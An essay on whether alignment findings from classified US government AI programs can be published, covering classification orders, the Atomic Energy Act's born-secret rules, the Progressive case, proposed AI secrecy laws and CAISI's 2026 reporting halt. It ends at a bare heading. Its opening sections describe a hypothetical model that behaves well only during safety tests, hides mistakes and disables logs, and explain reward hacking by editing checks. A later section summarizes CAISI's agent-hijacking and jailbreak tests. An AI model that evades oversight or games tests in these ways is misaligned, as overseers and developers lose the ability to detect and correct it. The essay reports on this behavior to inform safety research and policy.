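# Publishing alignment research produced inside a classified government AI program

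## Alignment research, government secrecy and outside researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Companies, universities and nonprofit groups publish much of it, so a developer who discovers that a training method produces deceptive models can warn everyone else who uses it. A government that built advanced AI in secret would also do alignment research, because it would need to control its systems. But the results would be classified from the start, and outside researchers would see them only if someone with the authority to release them chose to do so.

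Suppose a classified government program trains a model to do long engineering jobs with little supervision. The staff find that the model has learned to recognize safety tests and behaves well only during them. At other times it hides its mistakes and switches off the logs that would expose them. The staff trace this behavior to a training step that nearly every AI developer uses. A company outside the program is a few weeks from finishing a model trained with the same step, and that model is passing its safety tests, as the program's model did at first. The staff know what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it, but telling the company without permission could be a crime.

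The company's safety team are outside researchers, meaning people who work on AI safety but not for the program, and who have no clearance to see what it does. How much they lose from the secrecy depends on how closely the secret system resembles their own. They would learn little from a failure peculiar to one unusual design, but a failure that comes from a common training method could already be in their models.

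### What alignment research produces

Developers often train a model to write software by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. Some models learn to edit the checks instead of fixing the program, so the reward goes up but the software still does not work. Researchers call this well-known failure reward hacking.

To find out whether a model does this only when it can get away with it, researchers can run a test: give the model the same task twice, once with signs that people are watching and once with signs that nobody is. If the model tampers only in the second case, its good conduct depended on supervision. (A model that recognizes both situations as staged will pass anyway, which is what makes the failure in the imagined program so hard to catch.)

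To fix the same problem through training, developers might move the checks to a place the model cannot edit, add hidden ones, and retrain the model with a penalty for tampering. This may work, but it may also teach the model to tamper in ways the penalty misses, so developers have to test the model again before they can trust the fix.

All of these are safety findings, which are results that help prevent harm from an AI system. The term is slightly broader than alignment and includes, for example, the discovery that users can trick an otherwise obedient model into explaining how to make a weapon. A capability secret is information that would help a rival build a more powerful AI system or learn how powerful one is. The same sentence can be both a safety finding and a capability secret. Other developers could take "The model began to deceive its testers after ten times the usual amount of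 training" as a warning, but a rival could also learn from it how much training the program has done.

US national security agencies already have orders to do something close to alignment research, under different names. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, directs agencies to prioritize research on "steerability" and "controllability". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, toward AI security, such as protection from cyberattack. The emphasis does seem to have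 shifted, but the memorandum's research order suggests that the technical work is continuing, at least where a military or intelligence mission needs it.

It is much less clear where the results of that work would go. The memorandum calls for standard methods of testing national security AI, written "at appropriate classification levels" and reviewed before publication "where appropriate". It also provides for joint exercises with willing companies and a reserve of non-governmental experts to help agencies. Its public text contains no instruction to share findings about AI failures with researchers at large.

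### How information becomes classified

Classification is an official decision that information must be kept from people without clearance and a need to know. The basic US rules come from an executive order that President Obama signed in December 2009, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. In the text that the White House published, an official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

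- The official is an "original classification authority": the president, the vice president, the head of an agency or another official whom the president designates, or someone who has received the power from one of them in writing.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of the categories that the order lists.
- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

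The second condition leaves outside researchers some freedom to publish. If a university group with no government ties discovers the same failure on its own, the order does not cover its paper. A separate statute sets a stricter rule for nuclear information in the category called Restricted Data. The third condition leaves outside researchers almost no such freedom, because the listed categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to it. An alignment failure in a military AI system easily fits both categories.

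The fourth condition also determines the level of secrecy. Under *Executive Order 13526* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), information is Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage", Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Confidential, the lowest level, if any damage is expected. In each case the official must be able to identify or describe the harm.

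A clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. To see any particular information, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that someone who already holds the information has judged that the person requires it for an authorized government task. An AI company's safety researcher with a Top Secret clearance for another contract would therefore have no right to read the imagined program's report. Even inside the program, the people who test models might not get to see how their colleagues trained those models.

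Few documents go through the four-part decision individually. Most classification is derivative, which means that a person who restates, summarizes or builds on classified information must carry its marking over to the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. Programs organize this with a classification guide, which lists, topic by topic, what is secret and at what level.

In the imagined program's first month, an official might have written a classification guide that made the details of all training methods Secret. Two years later, a researcher writes a four-page report on the model that games its safety tests, and one paragraph names the training step responsible. The guide covers that paragraph, so the researcher marks it Secret, and the whole report takes the marking of its most sensitive part. A colleague's summary is also Secret if it names the step. Nobody has asked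 whether other developers need the warning, or whether a version without the paragraph would be enough. The guide's author could hardly have asked, since nobody knew about the failure at the time.

So a finding stays secret by default. To release it, someone has to notice that it matters outside the program, then either prepare a version that leaves the secrets out or persuade an official to declassify it, which means deciding that the information no longer needs protection. Neither process starts automatically, even when the finding describes a dangerous failure.

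### Reasons to release and reasons to withhold

The most direct use of a safety finding is to avoid the harm. The company in the example could drop the training step, or delay its release while it looked for the same behavior. To know where to look, a competent team might need only a warning that models can learn to recognize a certain kind of test, with a rough indication of the cause.

Checking the finding takes much more information. The program's staff might have blamed the wrong training step, or their fix might have hidden the symptom without removing the cause. Outside researchers would want to reproduce the failure in other models, which would require a description of the method and probably some of the data. The program also has reason to want outside checks, because its staff are few and share assumptions, and their superiors may be impatient to put the system to work. If nobody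 outside can test a fix, the government could rely on one that does not work.

Outside researchers would also build on the finding. They might devise a better test or show that two apparently separate failures have one cause, and the program's staff could then read the published work. Without release, people inside the program read everything published outside and share nothing in return. This seems to benefit the program in the short run, but it benefits less if outside researchers spend those years working on the wrong problem.

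The case for secrecy rests on the fear of losing a technical lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a US government effort to build superhuman AI would involve, makes this case strongly. It takes seriously the possibility that such a system would give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage, and describes today's frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, especially by China. On this view, almost any published detail could help a rival. An account of a failure might reveal that a training method works well enough to be worth copying, and a fix could help even more, because it might correct the flaw that keeps a rival from using a powerful but unreliable model.

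That last possibility could be a reason to share the fix or to withhold it. Deciding which is probably the hardest question about release, and officials who agree on every technical fact could still disagree about it. A government should keep the fix to itself if the main danger is that a rival gets ahead, but it should want the rival to have the fix too if the main danger is that somebody, anywhere, loses control of a powerful system.

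The other fear is that publication will expose weaknesses. If a military planning system gives bad advice when certain phrases appear in its input, an enemy could use a paper describing those phrases to trigger the failure. The objection to release is strongest while the system is in service and unrepaired, and it weakens once the operators have fixed the fault. But the warning to other developers loses value over the same period, as they finish their models and encounter the failure themselves.

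Both fears assume that secrecy works. *America's Superintelligence Project* itself says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading US laboratories. If a government program were as easy to penetrate, withholding a finding would keep it from outside researchers but not from China. The report argues for much tighter security, which is a reasonable answer only if that security works. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern about current policy, that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

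### Classified AI development as of December 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. As of early December 2026, the US government has not publicly acknowledged training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) under classification. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't done so, since the existence of such a program might itself be secret, and it is not evidence about other governments.

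The nearest candidate is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department has led since November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Most of what the department describes is open or relies on companies. At the mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a first supercomputer. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the mission's AI agents run on frontier models from US industry. Some of these models are tuned for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The laboratories also train specialized models for fields such as chemistry and materials.

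One Genesis project will make its models public. In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of science models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will find the computing power and train the first model, Genesis-Science-1, while the department's scientists supply materials and evaluate the results.

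Genesis also includes classified work. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* highlighted the weapons work among its first public challenges, and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the NNSA will focus on "classified AI development". That phrase could cover anything from tuning a commercial model to training a new one, but it does rule out the claim that no classified AI development exists.

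The June memorandum gives agencies more room to "develop AI technologies internally" where security or the mission makes commercial models unsuitable, while still giving preference to commercial models. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says these will "run" future AI systems at scale. Running systems is different from training them, although much of the same hardware can do both. A classified annex to the memorandum was due in early September and may contain more detail.

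The government certainly uses companies' models in secret. In May 2026 the Pentagon made deals to bring systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX onto its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute, an official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and military users were working with models from OpenAI and xAI instead. In all these cases a company trained the model, and the military's use of it is secret.

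An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review in which companies give the government up to 30 days with a new model before wider release. It also set up a classified process for deciding which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. The administration does not plan to publish the rules, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models they cover. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Testers in such a review can make safety findings about a product the public will soon use. Outside researchers have also lost a public source of government results, because reports from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, are no longer published.

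Companies also keep secrets unrelated to classification. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that as of early 2026 the leading companies' unreleased models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Unlike a government researcher who finds a failure in a classified system, a company can generally publish a failure in one of its unreleased models whenever it likes.

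The government's reliance on commercial models strengthens the case for releasing its alignment research. A military copy of a commercial model shares most of its training with the public version, so a failure found in the military copy quite likely exists in the public version too. The company could fix both if it learned of the failure.

Publishing alignment research from classified programs may become harder. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder, a technology news site relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the new models as separate versions for military use only. A model that has learned from surveillance reports may repeat pieces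 of them in its answers, so a transcript that proves a failure could contain secrets. The researcher would then have to classify the evidence, even if the failure came entirely from the company's original training.

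## How the law makes research secret

Two US legal systems keep research secret. Under Executive Order 13526, information is open until an official decides that its release would damage national security. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The staff of a classified AI program would mostly work under the order. The Act still matters to AI research because some safety tests involve asking models about nuclear weapons, and because some writers have proposed a similar law for AI.

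### Secrecy by decision

After three changes of president, President Obama's order still set the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The order's category for scientific and technological matters is broad enough to cover almost any finding about a military AI system. The text published by the Information Security Oversight Office also includes a separate list of prohibitions that might help outside researchers. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the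 national security". If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified.

If the director of the imagined program overruled an engineer who warned about the training step, then had the failure report marked Secret so that nobody would find out, the director would violate the order. But the violation depends on the director's purpose, and the director could truthfully reply that the report names a training method, which the classification guide makes Secret. The order allows penalties, up to removal, for people who knowingly or negligently classify information against its rules. However, someone has to notice the violation first, and outside researchers can't complain about a report they don't know exists.

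Under the order, program staff and others who lawfully hold information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification if they think it improper, and they can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Appeals are slow. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the panel had more than 1,200 waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. The company in the example will finish its model in a few weeks, probably before an appeal could be decided.

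The bar on classifying basic research is probably weaker than it looks. The order does not define "basic", and the bar does not cover work clearly related to national security. A theorem about when trained systems exploit their reward would probably stay open even if a government mathematician proved it, but a fault in a military planning model would not. Most alignment research falls between these, because researchers experiment on a particular model to learn something general. The rule about doubt should favor openness in such cases, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Nearly the same wording of the bar appears in President Reagan's classification order (1982).

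Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new whose release would be damaging. The imagined program might produce ten short incident reports, each harmless enough to publish. Listed by date, they could show how quickly the program's models were learning to do longer jobs unsupervised, which is a capability secret. An official could then classify the list and leave the ten reports unclassified.

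Secrecy under the order expires. If the official can't name an earlier date, the usual term is ten years, but the official can set it as high as 25. Some information about weapons of mass destruction and human sources can stay secret longer. Ten years is a long time in this field. A finding classified in 2016 would be older than the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

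A separate policy protects research that the government funds but does not want to conduct in secret. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, after officials had worried for several years that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American campuses and conferences. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary work or the design and manufacture of products. These results are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. It may not leave the work unclassified and then forbid the researchers to publish, unless a statute gives it that power. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive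 in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

Under the directive, a university lab that studies deceptive models on a Defense Department grant can publish its findings unless the department has classified the project. The directive gives much less protection to findings from inside a secret program, because its definition depends on what scientists ordinarily publish, and nobody ordinarily publishes work from a program that has been secret from the start. A later president could also withdraw the directive without Congress's approval.

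### Secrecy from creation

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Energy Department's current regulations, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), repeat the Act's definition of Restricted Data. It means "all data" about:

- atomic weapons, meaning how people design them, make them or use them (the Act's word for use is "utilization");
- making "special nuclear material", which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
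- using that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category, which by now includes much of what engineers know about civilian reactors. It applies regardless of who produced or owns the data, or what harm their release would do. Information that meets the definition is therefore secret from the moment it is created, without any official decision. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, a column for lawyers, explained that in a case against the press, the government had to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

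The law requires an official decision only for release. The Energy Department inherited most of this job from the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the U.S. Code provisions that begin with *Policy of Commission*, it must determine which data "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security", and declassify them. The word "undue" allows for some risk. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of legal ways to restrict dangerous AI, the 1946 Act had set a stricter test, whether release would adversely affect the common defense and security. If the data relate mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, the Pentagon must agree to the release, and the president settles any disagreement.

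Although the Act is the country's strictest secrecy law, Congress also meant it to encourage some openness. Its policy section forbids sharing Restricted Data with other nations except under specific agreements, but directs that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged", on the grounds that scientific progress and public understanding need a "free interchange of ideas and criticism". The case for publishing alignment research is similar.

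The regulations make born secrecy somewhat milder in practice. The department presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of its Office of Classification has reviewed it. The director must decide whether release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, considering the benefits as well as the dangers. The dangers include helping another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and the benefits include public education, economic growth and cheaper government programs. If significant doubt remains, the director can't classify the information. The department presumes that mathematics and basic science are unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are classified.

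The regulations also repeat the order's prohibitions on hiding error and embarrassment, and they add a prohibition on using the Restricted Data category to withhold information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety". A similar rule could be useful in a law on AI, although the word "solely" would cause trouble.

The two systems differ most in practice when officials do nothing. Under the order, a new fact that no classification guide covers stays open until someone with authority classifies it, whereas under the Act, a new fact that fits the definition of Restricted Data stays secret until someone declassifies it. The department reviews its guides at least every five years, but it does not automatically declassify documents containing Restricted Data, however old they are.

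### Private research and the SILEX case

The order does not cover research done without any government involvement, but the Act can. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives an extreme example: if a private citizen thought of a nuclear weapon design and wrote it on a napkin, the government could in theory claim a lawful right to the napkin.

A laser process for enriching uranium prompted that remark. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share, modestly for power stations and much further for bombs. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process, called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX), since 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought rights to develop it in 1996. In June 2001 a short notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary of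 Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process, which it did not identify, as privately generated Restricted Data.

The department followed a procedure it had adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticized classifying private work at all. Only the secretary or deputy secretary may decide to classify such work, the decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it publicly. The current regulations keep these rules. The public can therefore learn that something has become secret, but doesn't get enough information to judge whether it should have.

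Neither company contested the decision, and an official described the process to Secrecy News as "non-adversarial". The companies had little reason to fight, since an enrichment company needs government licenses and secrecy can keep competitors away from its methods. Classification did not stop the business either. Federal regulators later licensed a plant in North Carolina to use the enrichment process, over objections from arms control groups including the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

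Officials have recalled at least two cases similar to SILEX. Secrecy News corrected its claim that SILEX was unique after the department's classification director recalled at least one similar case, also involving lasers and isotopes. A former director recalled another, in which officials treated some of a private company's laser fusion technology as classified in the early 1970s. A public notice from 1972 shows how the government preferred to handle such cases. "Any person" working on isotope separation was to contact the Atomic Energy Commission once a process had been shown to work, and the Commission would then explain what was secret.

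This arrangement works only if there are few such people and most of them want something from the government. A leading AI company with defense contracts might cooperate in the same way, but a graduate student or a group that gives its models away would have much less to gain by cooperating.

### United States v. Progressive

The government's one serious attempt to enforce born secrecy against a publisher began in February 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned an article from the freelance writer Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no access to classified documents and worked from published material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and bad for public debate. The managing editor sent the department a copy and asked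 it to check the technical details.

Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, temporarily stopped publication the next day. On March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages until the court could decide the whole case. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

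The parties disagreed about whether there was still a secret to protect. Morland and the magazine said any diligent person could find the same information. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that public facts can become dangerous, and so subject to secrecy, once somebody selects and combines the right ones. Warren concluded that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. He was impressed by a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe scientists outside the weapons programs knew the design.

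Warren feared that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one at home, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

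He also had to explain why the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. That study described events at least three years old, he wrote, and the government had given no convincing reason why it threatened national security. In this case, a specific statute barred anyone with "reason to believe" that Restricted Data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation from disclosing it. He thought the danger would have justified an injunction even without the statute. Before ruling, he offered to appoint five mediators with clearances, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives, but no mediation took place.

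The injunction lasted less than six months. On Sunday, September 16, the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, about hydrogen bomb design. The Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, because there was little point in stopping one magazine from printing what readers could find in a newspaper. On October 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without an opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in November, as Morland later recalled. By then the magazine had spent $150,000 on lawyers.

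So no higher court has decided whether born secrecy is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press, whether the government may silence people who never held a clearance, or whether an author can create Restricted Data by combining public sources. Warren's decision was preliminary and binds no other court, but it shows that a judge who believes the danger is great enough may stop publication before the constitutional question is settled. The government's defeat came from a programmer's letter, and any secret that several people can work out independently can get out the same way.

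### Patents and exports

Two other laws can restrict private research, although neither would affect many alignment papers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency that considers an invention dangerous can have the patent office order the applicant to keep it secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The Act covers only inventions in patent applications, so it doesn't affect a researcher who publishes a safety test without applying for a patent.

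Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Sharing the information with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as sending it abroad. In the 1990s the government applied these rules to encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper describing it. A federal court in California agreed that computer code can be protected speech, but Mark and Scher note that the case never produced a precedent that binds other courts. The essay *Restricting Dangerous Research* describes a similar dispute over a professor named Junger, who could not admit foreign students to a course that used encryption software. A court ruled for Junger in 2000, after the Clinton administration had dropped most of the restrictions.

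Current export rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research. An American lab can therefore post an alignment paper publicly, but it might need a license to send unpublished details of a controlled technology to a colleague overseas.

### Which AI findings could be Restricted Data

The failure in the imagined program is not Restricted Data, because the discovery that a model behaves well only during safety tests has nothing to do with the design of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium or the generation of nuclear power. This would be true even if the program belonged to the nuclear weapons laboratories, since the Act's definition depends on the subject of the information, not on who employs the person who found it. Officials could classify the finding under the executive order, subject to all of that order's limits.

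If the model had hidden its mistakes while working on a warhead component, the transcript might contain Restricted Data even though the lesson drawn from it did not. A failure in a system that helped to plan or control the use of nuclear weapons might itself concern their "utilization". The department presumes that weaknesses which expose US nuclear weapons to sabotage or unauthorized use are Restricted Data, so the staff would probably have to treat such a finding as secret until the department had reviewed it.

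Tests of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon are the most likely to fall under the Act. A good answer key for such a test would contain weapon design information, and even the list of questions could reveal which problems a bomb designer finds hard. A bare result, such as a statement that the model gave no useful help, might be safe to publish, but outside researchers couldn't check it.

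Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case and on the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. The government then classified his work. On their reading, a trained model's weights might be born secret too, if people can get nuclear secrets out of the model. They think this is more likely for models that anyone can download, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter the answers.

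No court has tested any of this, and the part about the model itself seems the most doubtful. It would make sharing an ordinary-looking download illegal because of information that no user may yet have asked it for. The argument about a company's knowledge is stronger. The Act punishes disclosure by someone with "reason to believe" that the data will be used against the United States, and Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren more or less inferred this from the danger of the article. A company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to claim ignorance. Companies therefore have a reason to say less about the risks they find, which is bad for outside researchers.

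An uncleared company also has trouble finding out whether its chatbot has produced Restricted Data, because its staff may not know whether an answer about bomb design is correct. A government expert would know, but the department's regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or secrecy of such information when it appears in the open literature, since confirmation would help an enemy. The same caution would presumably apply to a chatbot's answer. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that small developers can use, because private conversations with officials work only for a handful of large companies.

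### Proposals to make AI research born secret

Mark and Scher make the fullest case for applying the nuclear model to AI. Under their proposal, Congress would let certain agencies classify sensitive AI research, including research done outside the government, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other secrets. They argue that an agency could not create this system on its own, because courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great national importance. They also want Congress to exempt the agency from parts of the usual rulemaking procedure, since the rules could fall behind the technology during months of notice and comment.

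*Article VIII* of a draft treaty proposes an international version. The treaty is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The draft creates a category called Restricted Research for work on AI algorithms and hardware, and divides it into research that governments would control and research they would ban. A technical body could move the boundary as conditions changed or when researchers asked. The notes cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

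One good argument for such a system comes from history. Mark and Scher recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940, before any law required it. One result they withheld was that graphite would make an excellent moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can keep going. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the measurement may have delayed the German program by years. However, the measurement was a capability secret, and the argument for hiding it doesn't extend to a warning about a dangerous fault.

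A statute would have to separate the two, starting with its definition of the subject. The nuclear definition works fairly well because it refers to weapons and special materials, physical things that few people handle. AI has no obvious equivalent, because students train small models with largely the same methods that developers use on the most powerful ones. Congress could cover "all data concerning the training of models" above a certain amount of computation, but because the failure in the imagined program comes from a training step, that definition would make the warning secret along with the method. The threshold would also need constant revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A definition based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely, but researchers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes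 only after describing the method in public.

Congress could try to exempt safety findings from classification. If it copied the nuclear exemption for information bearing "solely" on health and safety, it would release very little, since a useful account of an AI failure nearly always includes something about how the model works. A better precedent might be the Energy Department's presumption that it is unclassified that nuclear weapons use certain safety features, such as fire-resistant parts. An AI law could likewise presume that the existence of a failure is unclassified and let officials decide which details to withhold.

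The statute would also need a test for release and an official to apply it. The test could be "undue risk", provided that the official had to consider the risk of leaving other developers ignorant. Reviewing the guides every five years would be far too slow. Congress would also have to decide how an author would know that a result is secret. Someone who designs a bomb on paper probably suspects that the design is secret, but someone who finds a more reliable way to train a chatbot might not.

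Even a well-drafted law would face a constitutional challenge. A government ban imposed before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that to justify one, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. For nuclear weapons, the government could cite Hiroshima as evidence of what they do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had produced no comparable demonstration, and that a court might have to rule before there was one. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes would help the government if a judge took the risk of catastrophe from AI as seriously as Warren took nuclear war. It would help much less against an alignment paper, because suppressing the paper could be the more dangerous mistake.

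Enforcing the law might be harder than winning in court. A prosecutor who charges someone with revealing a secret may have to reveal more of it at trial, which is one reason agencies often settle for firing people or withdrawing their clearances. Those penalties don't affect a researcher who has neither a government job nor a clearance. Nuclear secrecy was also easier to maintain because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, and knowing how to build a bomb is of limited use without them. AI researchers can copy a method in seconds and try it, at least on a small scale, with equipment they already own. The law would not apply to foreign researchers, and *Restricting Dangerous Research* concludes from the encryption controls that one country can do little to stop research from spreading to others.

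Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool even for nuclear secrets, once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct them. They suggest that governments might do better to focus on later steps between knowing how to do harm and doing it. For nuclear weapons, that could mean guarding the materials. The equivalent for a dangerous AI system is less obvious, because it needs no rare material beyond the chips it runs on.

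A born-secret law would also take away a freedom that outside researchers have now. Suppose the company in the example worked out for itself why its model behaved well only during tests. Today it could immediately warn every other developer, even if a government program had already classified the same finding. Under an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, it might first need the government's permission.

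## What happened to US government AI safety findings in 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped publishing its AI test results, although Congress has passed no born-secret law for AI. An executive order classified some of the testing, and officials reportedly told the main testing center to stop issuing public reports on the rest. The results should have been easier to release than anything from a secret program, because the models came from companies and many were already on sale.

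### What CAISI used to publish

The main testing center, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On May 1, 2026, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared the model's scores with those of three American models. DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one mathematics contest, the two models scored 97% and 100% respectively.

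To combine such different scores, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school exams. It assumed that each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. DeepSeek's model came out at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. The American model's odds were therefore more than ten times as good. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two.

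The report also disclosed the computing budgets, settings and prices, and stated that CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI withheld the tasks in PortBench, a software test it had built, presumably because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Outside researchers could repeat much, but not all, of the evaluation.

That evaluation was about capability. A September 2025 NIST report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, contained clearer safety findings, which a business could use immediately when choosing a model. CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked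 passwords. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but the public never saw most of its work. Its recent public reports, including its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, concentrated on Chinese models because the president had directed it in his AI Action Plan to publish those evaluations. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. In late 2024, however, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart jointly published pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. But by 2026, outside researchers were learning more from CAISI about Chinese models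 than about the American models they were more likely to use.

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before release. In one sign of trouble before June, the page with the details disappeared from the department's website, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News.

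### Executive Order 14409

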